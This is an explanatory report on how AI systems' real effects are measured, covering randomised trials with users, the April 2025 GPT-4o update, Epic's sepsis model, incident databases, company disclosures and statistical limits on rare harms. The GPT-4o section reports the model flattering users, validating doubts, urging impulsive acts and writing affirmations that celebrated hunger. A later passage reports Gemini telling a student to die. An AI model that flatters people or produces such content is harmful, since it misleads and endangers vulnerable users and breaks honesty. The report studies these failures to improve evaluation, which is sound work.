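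The records of what participants did are at least as informative as the success rates. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to follow in text. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. For one of the tasks, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, don't test any of this.

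Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable. People have had more practice with AI since the summer of 2025, and the models have improved greatly. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the study's advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

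### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known example of a mismatch between what users believe AI does for them and what it actually does comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already needed to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

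Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so asking the programmers would have given the wrong answer. Coding benchmarks would also have missed the slowdown, because they score a finished program and leave out the time someone spends writing requests, waiting, and checking or repairing the result.

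METR's second experiment did not find that slowdown. It began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because so many developers refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. People who run several AI agents at once also struggle to say how long any one task took.

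Random assignment can't correct for people and tasks that never enter the experiment. METR is considering several remedies. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay, so that working without AI is more bearable, or give every developer the same fixed task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

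Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial is a good reason to treat them with caution. The people METR (2026) surveyed for a report in May estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in that trial had been.

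### Designing better trials

Trials take time, and AI models change within months. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, but *Nature Medicine* did not publish their paper until February 2026. Because of this delay, a provider can always say that its current model is better than the one in the study.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing access to an evolving product instead of one version of it. Google let Gemini update itself during the Sierra Leone trial, as it would have in any other classroom, and Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell which version produced the result. *StudentBench* (2026) avoids this with a standing experiment that randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to a human tutor, one of several AI tutors or no tutoring. New AI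 tutors join as they become available, so researchers can test each one with real students without designing a new trial.

Teachers can also run short trials themselves. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British students assigned to an AI science tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students who revised as usual. But 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the tutor group missed the final test. If the control students who missed the test were mainly strong ones, the tutor looks better than it is. Short trials also miss slow changes, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise. Studying those changes takes years, so the results will be about an older model.

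Findings about people may stay true for longer than findings about a particular model. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, whichever chatbot they use.

Narrow samples are another weakness. METR's 16 programmers were experts on their own projects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 96 Google engineers were given a complex task, and AI made them an estimated 21% faster or so. Either result alone would have been a poor guide to programmers in general.

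Testing AI systems at many sites helps. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Each instructor designed a tool for their own class, so the positive result shows the effect of supporting instructors to do that rather than the effect of any one tutor. The researchers compared how exam results changed from earlier years in classes with and without AI, a method called difference-in-differences. If average marks rose from 70 to 74 in classes with AI and from 68 to 69 in classes without it, the estimated effect would be 3 points (4 − 1). This accounts for some classes having higher marks to begin with. The study excluded classes that allowed AI in exams.

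An average can conceal harm to a minority. Suppose a medical chatbot leads 150 of 1,000 people to replace a wrong decision with a right one, and 50 people to do the opposite. On average, the share of right decisions rises by 10 percentage points. A trial can't identify the 50, because it observes each person either with the chatbot or without it.

A test with users can compare effects across groups, such as students with weak maths skills or people without a doctor. Researchers need to define these groups beforehand, because anyone who looks at enough groups will find one that seems to have been harmed. Comparing groups also takes more people, about four times as many to estimate the difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample as precisely as the overall effect.

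Even large trials can miss rare disasters. If none of the 1,500 people in a chatbot trial comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of people. At that rate, 200,000 of a product's 100 million users would come to serious harm. Only monitoring after release covers enough users to find harms that rare.

Effects on whole institutions are the hardest to test. If half the students in a class get a tutor, the teacher may have more time for the other half, who then learn more too. A comparison of the two halves would miss that benefit. Researchers can measure it by assigning whole classrooms, schools or hospitals, as all three tutor trials did with classrooms, grades or instructors.

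The price is a less precise result, because students in the same class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. Statisticians estimate how much information remains as:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*n* is the number of students, *m* the number in each class, and *ρ* the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The Sierra Leone study had 1,763 students in classes of about 37. If *ρ* were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 215 students assigned individually, before adjusting for earlier test scores. This helps explain the wide interval around Google's result.

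An organisation that plans to give everyone a system can still test its effects by introducing it in a random order. A hospital group could draw lots to decide which hospitals start first, and those still waiting would serve as the control group. The proof course used a simple version of this design with students. The design works well for effects that appear before the last hospital joins, such as changes in waiting times or in how often doctors overrule the software.

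Researchers cannot randomly assign entire economies or news systems to use AI. A trial in one firm may show that its staff work faster with AI, but not what happens to wages when every competitor adopts it too. For such effects, Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies, since the direct effects may not be known until after release. Researchers can also compare countries and industries that adopt AI at different times, though the early adopters will usually differ from the rest in other ways.

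## Measuring effects after release

A test before release covers only the users, tasks and hazards that someone thought to include. After release, people use the system for problems nobody planned for, and there are so many users that even rare harms occur. In two well-documented cases, a system did well in its maker's tests and then did worse in use.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists intended improvements, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data.

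OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. It then adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

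The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought it felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts.

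An A/B test is a kind of randomised trial, but random assignment makes the comparison fair only for what the researchers measure. This test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A chatbot that told users about the flaws in their plans might have scored worse.

After the release, the model paid people compliments, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

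By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company's first public explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

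OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates and state their known limitations.

OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. A provider therefore can't rely on an old test, even if the model hasn't changed, because flattering answers do more harm when people start asking about their marriages or medication.

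### The Epic sepsis model

OpenAI found its mistake within days, but it took about three years for outsiders to publish a thorough check of a tool that hundreds of American hospitals were using to detect sepsis. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the first version of the tool in 2018. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high.

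A common measure of a sepsis prediction model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's fact sheet put its model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

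*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Alerts could have helped most with sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but the model identified only 183 such patients, 7% of all sepsis cases.

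Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Like the developer of the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, Epic had chosen a quantity that was easy to find in the records.

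Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the unadjusted model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

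| Model and setting | AUC per hospitalisation | Sepsis cases caught | Patients with an alert who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, a level the researchers set | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Boston area | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better. On the same patients in the four health systems, the first version's AUC was only 0.65 to 0.84. But measuring performance per hospitalisation makes both versions look better than they are in use, because a nurse or doctor has to deal with each alert as it arrives. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every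 true one.

Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for a few hours to give staff some relief. In the Boston data, silencing them for eight hours cut a fairly good model's AUC to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which suppressed the later, correct alert.

Releasing a model also makes it harder to measure, because the model changes what doctors do. Researchers usually count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues were reassured to find that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version came into use. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to staff.

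None of these studies shows whether the sepsis model saves lives. Wong and colleagues say theirs was not designed to measure deaths. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. OpenAI could replace its model for everyone in a day, whereas each hospital has to find the fault and switch versions itself. Results from one hospital also may not hold at another. The first version did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

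### Logs, databases and reports

OpenAI relied on usage logs, the provider's records of users' questions, the system's answers and users' reactions. Logs are available quickly and cover everyone, including people who never complain. But they belong to the provider, contain private conversations and usually end when the person closes the app. A provider can see from a log that a chatbot told someone with chest pain to rest, but not whether the person had a heart attack that evening.

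Incident databases collect events in which the use of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Most entries come from news reports or members of the public. The AI Incident Database asks people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. This helps find new kinds of harm early, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how often harm occurs.

Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for a chatbot with 100 million users and 10 for one with 5 million. The smaller chatbot has a quarter as many incidents but five times as many per user. Journalists also pay more attention to famous companies, so the real gap may be larger. Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires knowing the number of users and the share of harms that get reported.

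Most incident reports in the databases also describe the failure but leave out the system's purpose. According to an article from the AI Incident Database on matching systems to past incidents, intended use is the most revealing thing to compare, because a single model may be involved in many unrelated applications. A hospital looking for past failures of similar tools therefore has to work out for itself which incidents involved them.

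A law can require more complete reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as well as events that caused harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a hazard sooner. If a pharmacist catches ten wrong doses from the same tool, the hospital learns about the problem without anyone getting hurt. But staff may not report near misses if they expect to be blamed for them.

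The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence of a product's performance and harms after it goes on sale. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

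Medical devices already have their own reporting rules, so the Act only requires their providers to report breaches of fundamental rights. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so most of these reports will not be required before then. Separate rules already require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents.

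The reports will go to authorities rather than the public. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also prevents hospitals from looking up a tool's record before choosing it. The FDA, which is considering more monitoring of generative AI devices after sale, will face a similar choice about what to publish.

### What companies disclose

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence in companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies have to tell investors about important risks and can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents.

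They sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types of harm, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had ever warned of that type of harm.

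In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company hadn't disclosed the relevant risk, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2% of "social system harms," which include disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

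Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference between disclosed and undisclosed harms. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings had already mentioned risks from "harmful content", so this type of harm counts as disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. No filing mentioned that type of harm. The first incident also shows that a phrase can count as disclosure even when it is so vague that it would hardly have warned the student.

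Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk in their filings once someone can make them pay for it. A driver injured in a crash can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over a weaker press. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they recorded disclosures and not costs. A company may also have reasonably decided that an incident was too small to interest investors, so a missing disclosure doesn't prove that the company broke the law or hid what it knew.

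Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose type no filing mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure of social system harms barely improved, with the share going from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. Filings already mentioned the risk for 58% of incidents when the company had provided the system, but for only 24% when it had just deployed it.

Each incident was also labeled by whether the harm arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse. These labels would help to show how much harm a test based on designers' intentions can miss. They are in the released dataset, but the paper doesn't report the results. The nearest figures are for "malicious actors and misuse", which account for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 with matching filings. That category covers deliberate abuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, so it excludes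 people who innocently use a tool for the wrong job.

Another classification, which Arcola AI produces with language models and MIT publishes, similarly tags about half of reported incidents as intentionally caused. Neither figure measures the share of all AI harm that is deliberate, because some kinds of harm are more likely to be reported than others. Deepfake scams attract news coverage, but a patient who loses a place in a care programme may never find out that software was involved.

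The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It is still good evidence that the public can't rely on companies' filings to learn what their systems do to other people. Making such information public can help. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that injuries at American mines fell after mine owners had to include safety records in their financial reports.

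### How much a clean record proves

A provider may say that nobody has been hurt by its product so far. How reassuring that is depends on how many times people have used it. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the probability of no harm in *n* uses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record, one can set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*. For small rates the answer is close to

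*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 uses without harm, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If only a tenth of harms come to light, the limit is ten times higher, or about 30/*n*.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

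Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. The margin of error on a count of *d* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*d*, so an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

By June 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 96 million miles without a human driver, too few to show that their death rate was below the national rate. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of them, the 3/*n* rule would have given an upper limit of about 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, well over twice the national rate. There had been at least one death, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

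Less severe crashes happen more often, so differences in their rates can be detected sooner. Over those 96 million miles, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and federal rules require it to report crashes.

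How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers depends on the crash rate used for the humans. The cars drive mostly in cities, where there are more crashes per mile than on rural motorways, so using a national average would be unfair to the company. Waymo's researchers use police records from the places where the cars operate and adjust them for the streets the cars use most. They also add an estimate of the minor injury crashes that people don't report to the police, since Waymo has to report nearly all of its own.

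This baseline includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. The results are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, but weaker evidence that they drive better than a sober, careful person in a new car. The comparison with surrounding traffic is closer to measuring Waymo's effect on a city's road safety. To measure that effect fully, researchers would also need to know how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled, because replacing a drive home from a bar improves public safety more than replacing a bus ride.

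Crash counts also leave out hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. The evidence came from the district rather than from Waymo, which recalled its software that December.

A common harm can be harder to measure than a rare one if it also happens without AI. Suppose a million people wear a wristband that estimates blood pressure, and 2,000 of them would have had a stroke that year anyway. Chance could move that number by 90 in either direction. If false reassurance from the wristband caused another 50 strokes, nobody could tell from the total. Investigators would have to look at individual cases, or compare the wearers with similar people who had no wristband.

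### Harms that come too late

One objection to learning from harmful effects is that people have to suffer them first. That may be tolerable when a chatbot flatters people for four days, but not when a system could help cause an epidemic or do damage that becomes visible only after it can't be undone.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the choice in a 1984 article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety". Society can make people pay after they cause harm, which gives them a reason to be careful, or it can set safety rules beforehand. He identified four considerations:

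| Consideration | Favours liability after harm | Favours rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | The regulator knows more than the company |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for the worst outcome | The harm could exceed everything the company owns |
| Likelihood of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The harm is slow, widespread or hard to trace |
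| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts have few cases | Checking compliance is cheap |

The second consideration matters most for disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $10 million would be well worth it. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and fear of liability alone wouldn't persuade it to spend the $10 million.

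The third consideration applies to the social harms that companies leave out of their filings, which liability can't address if nobody can sue. The first consideration often favors liability for AI, because providers usually know more about their systems than any regulator does. Shavell thought a combination of liability and regulation would usually be best. For AI, that could mean rules for the few outcomes that are disastrous or untraceable, a duty to share evidence about the rest, and liability when someone gets hurt.

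Regulators who act beforehand still need evidence. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network on their own. The network was hardened, and the testers had planted no way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

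These results measure capability, not deployed effects. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe performance with the safeguards on, as they are in public use. Nobody was defending the network, either. The tests therefore can't be used to predict how many companies criminals will break into with these models, but they do show, without a real victim, that a hazard exists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

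Requiring proof of safety before release can also cause harm. If a regulator had required 275 million miles without a death before Waymo could carry its first passenger, Waymo's cars would have stayed off the road well past 2025. If the company's figures are right, people would meanwhile have suffered serious injuries that its cars would have avoided. Delay is easiest to justify when the possible harm is large and permanent and the lost benefit is small or can wait.

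Providers can often release a system in stages instead of choosing between full release and none. Suppose an update to a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 users each week, and the provider needs a week to notice. Releasing it to 500 million people at once would harm 5,000 of them, while releasing it to 1% of them first would harm about 50. That is still enough cases for the provider to notice the problem, if it is looking for that kind of harm.

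Even if none of the 5 million people in the first stage came to harm in the first week, by the 3/*n* rule there could still be up to 300 cases a week after full release. The provider would have to keep watching for harm and be able to withdraw the update, as OpenAI did. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it, so it needs much stronger evidence of safety before release.
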